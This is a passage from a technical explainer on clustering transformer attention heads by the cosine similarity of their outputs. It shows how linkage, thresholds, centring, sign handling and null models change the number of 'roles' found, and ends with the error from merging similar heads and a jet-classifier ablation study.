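A and B merge first under every linkage, at a cosine of 0.92. C has a cosine of 0.84 with B and 0.62 with A, so its similarity to the group AB depends on the linkage. It is 0.84 under single linkage, (0.84 + 0.62) ÷ 2 = 0.73 under average linkage and 0.62 under complete linkage. D and E have a cosine of 0.78, so they merge after C joins AB under single linkage, but before C joins AB under the other two.

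| Merge | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B at 0.92 | A + B at 0.92 | A + B at 0.92 |
| 2 | AB + C at 0.84 | D + E at 0.78 | D + E at 0.78 |
| 3 | D + E at 0.78 | AB + C at 0.73 | AB + C at 0.62 |
| 4 | DE + F at 0.55 | DE + F at 0.525 | DE + F at 0.50 |
| 5 | ABC + DEF at 0.30 | ABC + DEF at 0.30 | ABC + DEF at 0.30 |

The number of groups at a threshold is six minus the number of merges at or above it.

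| Threshold | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst can therefore report any number of roles from one to five for these heads using the same measurements. The threshold matters more than the linkage here, because at any given threshold the three linkages produce group counts that differ by at most one.

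Lowering the threshold never increases the number of groups. Under all three linkages, no merge happens at a higher similarity than the one before it, so a lower threshold keeps all the earlier merges and may add more. Single linkage never gives more groups than the other two, because if the average or minimum of several cosines passes the threshold, at least one of them does.

If an analyst compares groups by the cosine between their mean vectors, a later merge can happen at a higher similarity than an earlier one. Stanford NLP's *Centroid clustering* calls this an inversion. For example, suppose three heads have vectors of length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.50. The first two heads merge at 0.50. Their mean has length 0.866, so its cosine with the third head is 0.50 ÷ 0.866 = 0.58, and the second merge happens at that higher value. A threshold of 0.55 would accept the second merge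 but reject the first, on which it depends.

The average can also be computed in more than one way. The version in Stanford NLP's *Group-average agglomerative clustering* averages the similarities of all pairs in the merged group, including pairs that were already together. For D, E and F, this gives (0.78 + 0.55 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.61 instead of 0.525. At a threshold of 0.60, F therefore joins D and E, and the count is two instead of three.

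The number of groups also depends on the software. The tables above follow SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, which can merge groups that are exactly at the threshold. *AgglomerativeClustering*, a function in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, keeps them separate, so it would leave two groups at 0.30 under every linkage and three at 0.50 under complete linkage. Exact ties are rare in real data, so the default settings are a bigger risk. By default, the scikit-learn function returns two groups whatever the data, and SciPy's cutting function uses a criterion other than similarity unless the analyst asks for a cut by distance.

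### Pairs that fail the threshold inside a group

At a threshold of 0.80, single linkage puts A and C in one group because both resemble B, although the cosine between A and C is only 0.62. This effect is called chaining, and longer chains can join heads that are even less alike. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two links can add up to 74 degrees, a cosine of 0.28, and three can reach 111 degrees, a cosine of −0.35. With five links, the first and last of six heads can write exactly opposite vectors, which cancel each other out, even though each head has a cosine of at least 0.80 with the next.

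Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* shows chaining in the tree of 30 news stories. Under single linkage, each of the last eleven merges adds only one or two stories to a growing group. Complete linkage on the same stories ends with two groups, one of 16 stories and one of 14.

Average linkage can also put pairs below the threshold in the same group. At a threshold of 0.70, it groups A and C because the two cosines it averages, one above the threshold and one below, have a mean of 0.73. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* notes that its own clusters of heads, made with average linkage, can include such pairs. Readers who see "heads grouped at 0.50" will easily assume that every pair in a group has a cosine of at least 0.50, but only complete linkage guarantees this.

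To keep that guarantee, complete linkage can separate heads that pass the threshold. At 0.80, B could form a group with A or with C, but not with both, because A and C don't pass the threshold with each other. The program merges B with A first, so C ends up alone even though its cosine with B is 0.84. One unusual head can have a large effect on the groups. Stanford NLP gives an example in which a single outlier splits four documents that obviously belong together.

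None of the linkages can avoid this problem, because similarity above a threshold is not transitive, whereas doing the same job is. Head A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. To produce separate groups, a clustering method then has to put some dissimilar heads together or some similar heads apart. Single linkage does the first, complete linkage does the second, and average linkage does some of each. If many heads fall in between others, as B does, the cosines do not support any particular division into roles.

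The count also doesn't show how large the groups are. According to scikit-learn's *Clustering*, agglomerative clustering tends to produce groups of uneven size, and single linkage is the worst for this. A group of 100 heads plus 44 heads on their own would count as 45 roles. The contents of the groups can be more stable than their number. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* clustered 20 heads in each of 17 models, using the same linkage and cut, and got from 3 to 13 groups per model. Yet in every model, one of the three largest groups resembled a pattern of attending to the odd symbol out in a sequence.

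### Methods that fix the number, and methods that leave heads out

Other clustering methods need different choices from the analyst.

| Method | What the analyst sets | Can a head belong to no group? |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | Linkage, and a threshold or a number of groups | No, but it can be a group of one |
| k-means | Number of groups | No |
| Spectral | Number of groups | No |
| DBSCAN | Neighbourhood size and minimum number of neighbours | Yes |
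| HDBSCAN | Minimum number of neighbours and minimum group size | Yes |

K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each head to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its heads, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The result can depend on where the centres start. Each centre defines one group, so the number of groups cannot be a finding. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used k-means to sort the attention heads of two protein models by their features and tried every number of groups from two to ten. One index was best at three groups in both models, but another behaved differently in each. The study chose three partly because two groups would have mixed heads that favour particular amino acids with heads that attend to fixed positions, which is a sensible reason but relies on already knowing those two roles.

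Spectral clustering treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and tries to divide the network into groups by cutting as little total link strength as possible. It too needs the number of groups in advance. In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) applied it to the heads of two versions of the image model DINOv2, with two to ten groups. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are and has a maximum of 1, stayed between 0.07 and 0.14. No number of groups stood out, and Książek and colleagues describe the groups as tendencies.

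Density-based methods form groups from regions where many points lie close together, and label points outside these regions as noise. DBSCAN needs a neighbourhood size, which works much like a threshold. If it is too small, most heads become noise, and if it is too large, they all become one group. HDBSCAN considers all neighbourhood sizes and needs only minimum numbers of points. *DeAR* (2026) uses it to avoid fixing the number of groups in advance, but it clusters phrases describing the heads of a vision–language model, not the heads' outputs.

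The number of roles depends on whether a head that fits no group is counted as a role or labeled noise. In the six-head example, F is alone at a threshold of 0.70, and agglomerative clustering counts it as a third role. A method that requires at least two heads per group would label F noise and find two roles. A head unlike all the others might have a unique job or hardly any job at all, and the cosines don't show which.

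### Heads that write opposite things

Cosines range from −1 to 1, and the analyst has to decide how to treat negative values. With signed cosines, heads that write opposite vectors are as dissimilar as possible and merge last, if at all. With absolute values, a cosine of −1 becomes 1, and the same heads merge first.

Suppose head C in the example wrote the exact negative of its output. Its cosines with the other heads would change sign, so BC would be −0.84 and AC −0.62. Clustering by absolute value would give the same groups as before, and single linkage would still put C with A and B at a threshold of 0.80. With signed cosines, C would be alone at every threshold in the table, and single linkage would give 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 groups instead of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

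The name movers and negative name movers of GPT-2 small push the prediction in opposite directions, so they do not share a role. But if their outputs had cosines near −0.9, clustering by the absolute value of the cosine would merge them into one role. Under single linkage, one strongly negative pair would be enough. Absolute values suit a different purpose, such as finding all the heads that adjust the same quantity in the residual stream, up or down.

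Geneticists face the same choice when they group genes by how their activity rises and falls together. *Signed weighted gene co-expression network analysis of transcriptional regulation* points out that many studies use absolute correlations, which hide the difference between activating and repressing a gene. According to *Gene co-expression analysis for functional classification and gene–disease predictions*, when two opposed genes end up in one group, each also brings in the genes that correlate positively with it, so groups that should be separate merge. *Is My Network Module Preserved and Reproducible?* notes that researchers have used both signed and unsigned networks successfully and that the choice depends on the application. For counting roles, the case for keeping the sign is stronger, because adding a name and suppressing it are different operations.

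According to scikit-learn, spectral clustering can fail when the similarities include negative values, so analysts may be tempted to drop the sign anyway. Rescaling each correlation $c$ to $(1 + c)/2$, as in the genetic studies, removes the negative values but still distinguishes positive from negative correlations. Opposite heads then have a similarity of 0, and unrelated heads 0.5. In agglomerative clustering, this leaves the order of the merges unchanged under all three linkages, but the threshold needs rescaling too, because 0.80 on the new scale corresponds to a cosine of 0.60.

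### One layer or the whole model

An analyst can cluster the heads of each layer separately or all the heads of the model together. Clustering one layer shows whether heads that read from the same point in the residual stream produce similar outputs. This helps an engineer who wants to shrink that layer. *HeteroCache* (2026), a method for reducing the memory language models need for long texts, compares each head only with others in its layer. It measures how much they overlap in what they attend to, and treats a head as redundant if it overlaps enough with any one of the others.

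Adding up the counts for separate layers does not give the number of roles in the model. Suppose heads A, C and D are in one layer and B, E and F are in the next. At a threshold of 0.70, no two heads in the same layer are similar enough to merge, so each layer has three groups, for a total of six. Clustering all six heads together gives three groups under single or average linkage. A and C end up in the same group only because of B, which is in the other layer.

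In the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, six of the seven classes have heads in two layers, and the seventh, the backup name movers, has heads in three. A clustering that sorted the heads perfectly within each layer would therefore find 15 groups in total instead of seven.

Clustering across layers avoids this double counting, but its results are harder to interpret. The cosines between outputs are still valid. However, two heads at different depths may write the same thing and still differ in how the model uses it, because a vector written in layer 2 is available to the heads of nine later layers, while one written in the last layer is available to none.

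Studies of whole models disagree about how far similarity follows depth. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured how much attention differed between each pair of BERT's 144 heads and mapped the heads so that similar ones lie close together. Heads from the same layer were often neighbours. In DINOv2, Książek and colleagues also found that heads in the last layers tended to group together, but some of these heads resembled heads from early layers more than they resembled their neighbours. They conclude that functionally similar heads often appear at different depths. Their measure is too crude to establish this, because for each image it records only the largest attention weight from one summary token to any part of the image. Two heads match if their attention is sharply focused for the same images, even if they focus on different parts of them.

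Neither study compared the heads' outputs. *HydraHead* did so for Qwen3-1.7B and found that in most layers at least one pair of heads had a cosine near zero. It concludes that the heads in a layer are not redundant copies. The lowest cosine in a layer is weak evidence for that, since a layer with 15 identical heads and one unrelated head would also have a minimum of zero. *HydraHead* has better evidence from translating each head's output into the token it most promotes. The 16 heads of a middle-to-late layer promoted many different tokens.

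## Ways of choosing a threshold, and counts that need none

A count of roles is only as good as the reason for cutting the tree of merges at a particular similarity. Round numbers such as 0.50 and 0.80 are conventions. A better choice might be a threshold that unrelated heads would rarely exceed by chance, one that gives clear or repeatable groups, or one that matches roles researchers already know.

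### Similarity above chance

Suppose that unrelated heads write in random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions. Rotate the space so that the first head's output, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the second head's scaled output. The squares of that output's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of

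$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between two random outputs has a standard deviation of 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. Among 10,296 pairs of random outputs in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.14.

This test excludes hardly any threshold an analyst would consider. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80 are 14 and 22 standard deviations above zero, and even 0.20 passes easily. Flattening makes the test even easier to pass. If each head contributes 1,000 independent tokens, the standard deviation drops to about 0.001, and almost any pair of real heads will differ from chance.

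The bigger problem is that real heads do not write in random directions. If two heads share a constant part equal in length to each head's varying part, their flattened cosine is 0.5 even when the varying parts are unrelated. A dominant coordinate can also produce large cosines at single tokens. If each head writes +50 or −50 into one coordinate and numbers of about size 1 into the other 767, two unrelated heads have a cosine of about 0.77 at half the tokens and −0.77 at the other half. Their 768-dimensional outputs behave as if they had fewer than two dimensions.

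A shuffled null deals with both problems. The analyst keeps the real outputs of both heads but pairs them at random, so that one head's output at token 5 might meet the other's output at token 812, and recomputes the cosine. Repeating this many times shows what cosines the two heads would have if they responded to the text independently. Constant parts and dominant coordinates survive the shuffle, so they raise the baseline and no longer count as evidence. (The test cannot work on the cosine of mean outputs, because shuffling does not change a mean.)

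The two made-up heads that write perpendicular vectors on nine tokens and the same long vector on the tenth have a flattened cosine of 0.92. In nine shuffles out of ten, the two long vectors land on different tokens and the cosine is 0.09. In the remaining shuffle, they land on the same token and the cosine is 0.92 again. A cosine of 0.92 would pass any usual threshold, but here it occurs by chance 10% of the time because it depends on a single token.

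The baseline also depends on what the analyst shuffles. If the analyst pairs outputs from different texts at the same position, the baseline includes any similarity due to position, so only similarity in how the heads respond to content can exceed it. Two heads that both mark position would then fail the test despite sharing a role.

A within-layer null compares a pair's cosine with those of all the other pairs in its layer, of which there are 65 in GPT-2 small. Heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so they are likely to share whatever inflates similarity at that depth. A threshold set, for example, at the 95th percentile of each layer adjusts for this, but about 5% of pairs pass it in every layer, however similar the heads are, so it would not show that all twelve heads in a layer did the same thing.

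Random inputs can also serve as a null. In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared the attention matrices of BERT's 144 heads on eight language tasks and on random sequences of tokens. They found that the similarities between heads on random tokens correlated highly with those on real sentences, and suggest that the special tokens BERT adds at the start and end of its input may be responsible, since some heads attend mostly to those. If so, part of the similarity comes from the input format and has little to do with language. But induction heads continue repeated patterns in random text as well, so subtracting all the similarity that remains on random tokens would also remove a real role.

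### Indices of separation

Another approach is to try many cuts and keep the one with the clearest groups. The silhouette score does this head by head. Let $a$ be a head's average distance to the others in its group, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the index is the average over all heads. The Davies–Bouldin index works with whole groups. For each pair of groups, it adds their average spreads around their centres and divides by the distance between the centres. It then takes the worst value for each group and averages these, so lower is better.

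A head alone in its group has a silhouette of 0 by convention, so a head with a unique role lowers the average just as a badly placed head does. This makes the index a questionable way to count roles. For the six heads in the earlier worked example, the average silhouette is 0.57 with two groups and 0.53 with three. The score with three groups is lower partly because F is alone in its group and scores 0.

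Książek and colleagues computed both indices for two to ten groups of heads in their two image models, using two collections of images. The table gives the best number of groups by each index, with the index value in brackets.

| Model and images | Best by silhouette | Best by Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, ImageNet | 8 (0.140) | 2 (1.109) |
| Larger model, ImageNet | 2 (0.082) | 2 (1.372) |
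| Smaller model, CIFAR-100 | 7 or 8 (0.103) | 9 (1.731) |
| Larger model, CIFAR-100 | 9 (0.109) | 2 (1.328) |

The indices agree in only one row out of four, where the silhouette is 0.001 higher for two groups than for three. The larger model's silhouette is highest at two groups with one set of images and at nine with the other, although its heads are the same. With separation this weak, the highest value in a row is very weak evidence of the number of roles. These groups also come from peak attention weights rather than outputs, so clustering the outputs could still give better-separated groups.

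Some methods are meant to find the number of groups automatically. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) compares heads by their attention maps and runs k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which each centre is itself a head, for every number of groups from two up to the number of heads. The score for a head is $1 - a/b$, where $a$ is the distance to its own centre and $b$ is the average distance to the other centres. With as many groups as heads, every head is its own centre, so $a$ is 0 and the score is 1, the highest possible. Maximising the score would therefore put every head in its own group. Livertovsky and colleagues instead look for the bend in the score's curve, beyond which extra groups add little, but the location of the bend depends on a polynomial whose degree the user chooses. That may be fine for compressing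 a model, which is their aim, but for counting roles it replaces one arbitrary setting with another that is harder to interpret.

### Stability under resampling

If groups reflect real differences between heads, they should reappear when the analyst repeats the clustering on part of the data. Guan, Leng and Li (2020) gave an early example of this test in *How Far Does BERT Look At*. They described each of the 384 heads of BERT-large by 21 numbers: its average attention to the token itself, to four kinds of special token or punctuation, and to tokens in 16 ranges of distance. A plot of the heads seemed to show four clusters, so they ran k-means with four. They then fitted the clustering ten times on random halves of the data. Between 94% and 96% of heads always landed in the same cluster, depending on the task the model had been trained for.

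Guan and colleagues got stable results with three and five clusters as well as four, and preferred four because people could tell those patterns apart. Their count therefore depends on what looked meaningful to them, since stability alone did not single out one number.

This is a general weakness of stability. Putting all heads in one group is perfectly stable. If the heads form one long, even cloud with no gaps, k-means with two groups will cut it across the middle nearly every time, although the boundary means nothing. And when each head's features are averages over many texts, resampling the texts barely changes them, so almost any clustering will look stable. Instability is more informative, because a count that changes from one half of the texts to the other is not worth interpreting.

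Removing heads gives better evidence that the four groups are meaningful. Removing all the heads that attend to nearby tokens cut BERT's accuracy at answering questions from 82.9% to 4.6%. Removing a group of about the same size, whose heads spread their attention widely, cut it only to 79.9%. So the clustering separated heads that matter much for this task from heads that matter little. But the test used only the four-way split, so it is not evidence that four groups are better than three or five.

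### Agreement with known roles

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) could compare their clusters with roles they had worked out separately. They studied a small language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. At many points during training, they estimated how much the model's predictions worsen when a head's weights move slightly at random, which gave each head a curve over time. They clustered the curves with four algorithms and watched which heads split off as they raised the number of clusters.

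In the second layer, all four algorithms gave much the same result. With two clusters, the two induction heads separate from six heads that predict common sequences of tokens. With four clusters, those six split into three pairs. One pair specialises in matching brackets, but in the analysis of what the heads do, the other two pairs showed no obvious difference from each other. With more clusters, the induction heads separate from each other, and one of them matters more for code and punctuation.

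The first layer is less tidy. It has one head that attends to the current token, two that attend to the previous token, and five sequence heads, one of which starts out specialising in runs of spaces. With two clusters, one contains the current-token, previous-token and spaces heads, and the other contains the remaining four sequence heads. With three, either the current-token head or the spaces head splits off into its own cluster, depending on the algorithm.

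This is encouraging for clustering, because most of the splits match something the heads do. It also suggests that there may be no single right number of clusters. In the second layer, two clusters separate induction from everything else, four pick out bracket matching, and a larger number separates two kinds of induction. Each is a correct description at a different level of detail. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that the silhouette, the Davies–Bouldin index and a third index did not work well with only eight heads per layer, and they chose the numbers of clusters by looking at the curves.

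Mostly the same clusters appeared in three more training runs of the same model. In one run, the method mistook a previous-token head for a current-token head, and in another it failed to separate the current-token head. The method relies on curves over training, which an analyst with only the finished model does not have. Heads that develop alike also need not have similar outputs.

An analyst could also use known roles to calibrate a threshold for outputs, by finding the similarity that best reproduces the seven classes in the circuit for sentences about Mary and John and then applying it to GPT-2 small's other 118 heads. The circuit's 26 heads form 325 pairs. Only 48 of these are within a class, and 28 of those 48 are pairs of backup name movers, the class with the arbitrary cut-off. Unless the analyst weights the classes equally, the threshold will mostly reflect this class, which is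 the least certain of the seven. Finding seven groups in the circuit would also not be evidence that there are seven, because the threshold was tuned to give that number.

### One cut for many models

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used the same threshold for all 17 of its models. In each model, it clustered only the 20 heads whose outputs best matched human brain recordings. It cut the clusters at a distance of 0.50, where distance is 1 minus the correlation between two heads' attention profiles (not their outputs). This gave between 3 and 13 clusters per model.

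To check the clusters, the study compared them with two templates from one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B. One template describes attention to repeated symbols, and the other describes attention to the symbol that occurs only once. The three largest clusters included a match for the single-occurrence template in all 17 models and for the repeated-symbol template in 13. The templates and clusters agreed only partly on individual heads. For each template, the study took the heads that matched it and found the cluster with the greatest overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either set. The average overlap was about 0.74 for both templates, roughly the overlap between two sets of seven heads that share six. The sets were identical in 4 of the 17 models. These overlap figures are a best case because the study picked the closest cluster afterwards.

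Across all heads of Llama-3.1-70B, similarity to one template correlated at −0.83 with similarity to the other. The two templates may therefore describe opposite ends of one scale, with many heads in between, rather than two separate types. The choice of threshold on such a scale would be largely arbitrary.

The same cut can be stricter for one model than for another, because noise lowers measured correlations. A model with 13 clusters may therefore not have more kinds of head than a model with 3. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in each measured profile is real and the rest is independent noise, a true correlation of $r$ is measured as $\rho r$. Two heads with a true correlation of 0.80 and $\rho = 0.6$ would have a measured correlation of 0.48 and fail the cut. With more prompts per head, $\rho$ rises, the pair passes, and the number of clusters falls. The same applies to centred outputs,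 so an analyst who doubles the number of texts may count fewer roles even though the heads have not changed.

The clusters also depend on the distance function. Bian and colleagues used seven distance functions to compare BERT's attention matrices. Four of them compare two heads token by token and average the distances. These four gave similar clusters, separating the first four layers, the middle six and the last two. The other three compare whole matrices, and they placed the middle ten layers close together.

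Bian and colleagues also trained models with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to see whether dropout makes heads redundant. As dropout rose from 0.2 to 0.7, heads grew more alike by one of the whole-matrix distances and less alike by one of the token-by-token distances, so whether redundancy appears to rise or fall can depend on the choice of distance.

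### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would remove these choices. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no rule can do everything one would reasonably ask. He considered any method that takes the distances between items and returns a division into groups, and he stated three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the groups.
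- Richness: every possible division into groups is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow, the groups stay the same.

No method satisfies all three conditions. With two heads, there is only one distance, and changing it only changes the scale, so a scale-invariant method must always merge the heads or always keep them apart. Either way, it is not rich. The proof for more than two heads takes more work. Any two of the conditions are compatible, which Kleinberg showed using single linkage with different rules for when to stop merging.

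| Stopping rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| At a fixed number of groups | Richness |
| At a fixed distance | Scale invariance |
| At a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

Fixing the number of groups is useless for counting them, because the count is chosen in advance. If the threshold is a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it rises when two distant groups move farther apart and increase that distance, and heads elsewhere may then merge although their own distances have not changed. A fixed threshold on cosine similarity is a fixed distance threshold, so it is not scale-invariant.

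The theorem alone does not count against a fixed threshold. Scale invariance makes most sense for distances in arbitrary units, where switching from metres to feet should not change the groups. Cosines have no units, and a cosine of 1 always means the same direction. It would be strange to treat heads 5 degrees apart the same as heads 80 degrees apart.

But head outputs can undergo exactly the change of scale that Kleinberg had in mind. Suppose that all heads share a constant part of length $a$, and that their varying parts have length 1 and average zero. If two heads have a cosine of $c$ after centring, their flattened cosine before centring is $(a^2 + c)/(a^2 + 1)$, and the distance between them is

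$$1 - \frac{a^2 + c}{a^2 + 1} = \frac{1 - c}{a^2 + 1}$$

The shared part divides every distance by $a^2 + 1$, which preserves the order of the merges but changes the number of groups at any fixed threshold. For $a = 1$, a threshold of 0.80 on uncentred outputs is equivalent to 0.60 on centred ones, so the six heads in the worked example form three groups instead of five under average linkage. For $a = 2$, the same threshold is equivalent to 0, and even unrelated heads merge. A threshold copied from another study is meaningless unless both studies treated the constant part the same way.

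### Effective rank

An analyst can avoid the threshold altogether by counting independent directions. Put the cosines between $H$ heads in an $H \times H$ table, with ones on the diagonal, and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_H$. These add up to $H$, and each one measures how much of the heads' output lies along one shared direction. Divide each by the total to get shares $v_i$. The effective rank is

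$$\exp\left(-\sum_i v_i \ln v_i\right)$$

It equals $H$ if all heads are perpendicular, because the eigenvalues then have equal shares, and 1 if all heads are identical, because only one eigenvalue is then nonzero.

Suppose the outputs of two heads have a cosine similarity of $c$, and the output of a third is perpendicular to both. The eigenvalues of the three heads' cosine similarity matrix are $1 + c$, $1 - c$ and 1.

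| $c$ | Eigenvalues | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.8, 1, 0.2 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.89 |

The count falls smoothly as the two heads become more alike. It is 3.35 for the six heads in the worked example.

The last row of the table shows that effective rank is not a number of groups. Two identical heads and one different head form two groups, but their effective rank is 1.89 because the groups are unequal in size. The gap can be much larger in larger models. If 100 heads are identical and another 44 are perpendicular to them and to each other, there are 45 groups, but the effective rank is 5.9. Another common formula, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, gives 2.1. Effective rank also ignores the sign of a cosine. Two heads that write exactly opposite vectors have eigenvalues of 2 and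 0, so a name mover and its opposite would count as one.

The result also depends on centring, as a study of memory-saving attention shows. In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which each head has its own keys and values, and others in which all heads in a layer share one set. They measured the diversity of the heads by comparing their QK maps, which determine where heads attend, rather than their outputs. They computed the effective rank with and without centring, but their centring subtracts the average over heads, which removes what all the heads have in common. The centring used so far subtracts each head's own average over tokens from its output. They report percentages of the number of heads, which the table converts into counts.

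| Model | Heads per layer | Effective rank, not centred | Effective rank, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, separate keys and values | 6 | 5.72 | 4.94 |
| Small, shared keys and values | 6 | 4.36 | 4.70 |
| Large, separate keys and values | 18 | 17.80 | 16.92 |
| Large, shared keys and values | 18 | 15.52 | 16.38 |

Centring lowers the count for separate keys and values and raises it for shared ones. In the small models, this shrinks the difference between the two designs from 1.37 heads to 0.24. Sharing therefore appears to reduce the diversity of the heads a lot without centring, but hardly at all with it.

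Part of this is arithmetic, because subtracting the average over heads always removes one dimension. Six heads can have a centred effective rank of at most 5, and eighteen heads at most 17, but O'Neill and colleagues divide by 6 and 18. The small model with separate keys and values reaches 99% of its true maximum (4.94 out of 5), and the small model with shared keys and values reaches 94%. The first model's apparent drop from 95% to 82% is therefore not evidence of hidden similarity between its heads.

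O'Neill and colleagues interpret the rise from 4.36 to 4.70 as compensation, in which heads that must share keys develop more diverse queries. That may be right, but a component common to all the maps would be enough to produce a rise. For example, six heads with a similarity of 0.42 between every pair would have an effective rank of 4.35 before centring and exactly 5 after it. Only the first column includes what all the heads share, and which column is the better measure of diversity depends on the question.

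Noise raises the effective rank, just as it raises the number of clusters. Independent noise pushes all the cosines towards zero and the effective rank towards the number of heads, so a small sample of texts makes a model's heads look more diverse.

### What to report with a count

No single threshold has a compelling justification, so a study should report the number of groups at every threshold, along with the linkage, the pooling rule and whether it centred the outputs. A count that holds over a wide range of thresholds deserves more trust than one that holds over a narrow range. For the six heads under average linkage, there are two groups at thresholds from 0.30 to 0.525 and three from 0.525 to 0.73. These ranges are almost equally wide, so they give little reason to prefer either count.

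The study should repeat the sweep on shuffled outputs, with a separate random order for each head. If the real and shuffled curves coincide, the groups come from constant parts or dominant coordinates. It should also repeat the sweep on different halves of the texts and on samples of different sizes, and report how much the count varies and how often each pair of heads ends up in the same group. It could then report a range that another researcher could reproduce, such as "between 20 and 35 groups for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8", instead of a more striking single count such as "27 roles".

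## What high similarity does show: heads that can stand in for each other

When the outputs that two heads write to the residual stream have high cosine similarity, either output, scaled up, can supply most of their sum. This follows from geometry alone, so an engineer who wants a smaller model can use it without knowing what the heads do.

### The error from merging two heads

Suppose two heads in the same layer write $h_1$ and $h_2$, with lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and cosine $c$. An engineer removes the second head and multiplies the first head's output by a factor $\alpha$ to make up for it. We can split $h_2$ into a part parallel to $h_1$, of length $c\,\ell_2$, and a part perpendicular to it. Scaling the first head can replace all of the parallel part and none of the perpendicular part. The best factor and the squared error it leaves are therefore

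$$\alpha = 1 + c\,\frac{\ell_2}{\ell_1}, \qquad \|h_1 + h_2 - \alpha h_1\|^2 = (1 - c^2)\,\ell_2^2$$

If the two outputs both have length $\ell$ and their cosine similarity is $c$, the squared length of their sum is $2(1 + c)\,\ell^2$, and the merger loses a fraction $(1 - c)/2$ of that squared length.

| Cosine | Squared error, as a share of the removed output | As a share of the pair's sum | The same without rescaling |
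|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.8% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 10% | 27.8% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

At a cosine similarity of 0.95, merging the heads introduces little error. At 0.80, a common threshold, the merger does more harm than it might seem, because a squared error of 10% means an error vector about 32% as long as the sum. The last two columns also show how much the result depends on rescaling. Deleting one of two nearly identical heads without rescaling the other removes about half of their combined output.

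The same formula holds over many tokens if $c$ is the flattened cosine, because the engineer has to use the same factor for every token. It does not hold in general for the mean of the cosines at each token. Suppose two heads always write in the same direction, but the first writes lengths 1 and 10 on two tokens while the second writes 10 and 1. Their cosine is 1 at both tokens, but their flattened cosine is only 20 ÷ 101 = 0.20, and merging the heads loses 96% of the removed output. If the engineer can also add a fixed vector to the layer, the formula applies to the centred outputs instead.

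The error is also proportional to $\ell_2^2$, the squared length of the removed head's output, so it makes sense to remove the head with the shorter output. A head that writes very little can be removed whatever its cosine. A strongly negative cosine doesn't make a merger accurate. At −0.95, two equally long outputs almost cancel, and the merger's squared error is 97.5% of the squared length of their small sum.

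This argument covers only the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Later components could be sensitive to the part of it that is lost in the merger, so the engineer still has to test the model's predictions. The procedure also doesn't account for what the heads are for. Jin and colleagues, who merged heads after rotating them into alignment, list this as a limitation of their own method, which uses the heads' statistics but not their semantics.

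### Similar heads in the jet classifier

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* is the most direct attempt to check cosines between heads against ablations. It studies a model that classifies jets by whether they came from a top quark. The model has about 1.3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in its main layers, and six of those heads recover 97.3% of its score on the task. For all 15 pairs of these six heads, the paper reports the cosine between their mean outputs over 3,000 jets and how much ablating them lowers the model's average log-odds for "top quark" on jets that came from one.

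The study tests whether two heads interact by subtracting the sum of their single damages from their joint damage. The result is zero if the heads contribute independently. The table gives six of the pairs, where L0H1 is head 1 in layer 0. The damages for single heads follow from the sums the study reports.

| Pair | Cosine | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
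| L0H1, L0H2 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| L0H1, L1H3 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.57 | −0.44 |
| L1H1, L3H3 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.00 |

The three pairs with the highest cosines have the three most negative interactions, all about −1.5. No pair with a cosine below 0.5 has an interaction more negative than −0.44. The study treats negative values as a sign of redundancy and concludes that the ablations confirm the cosines.

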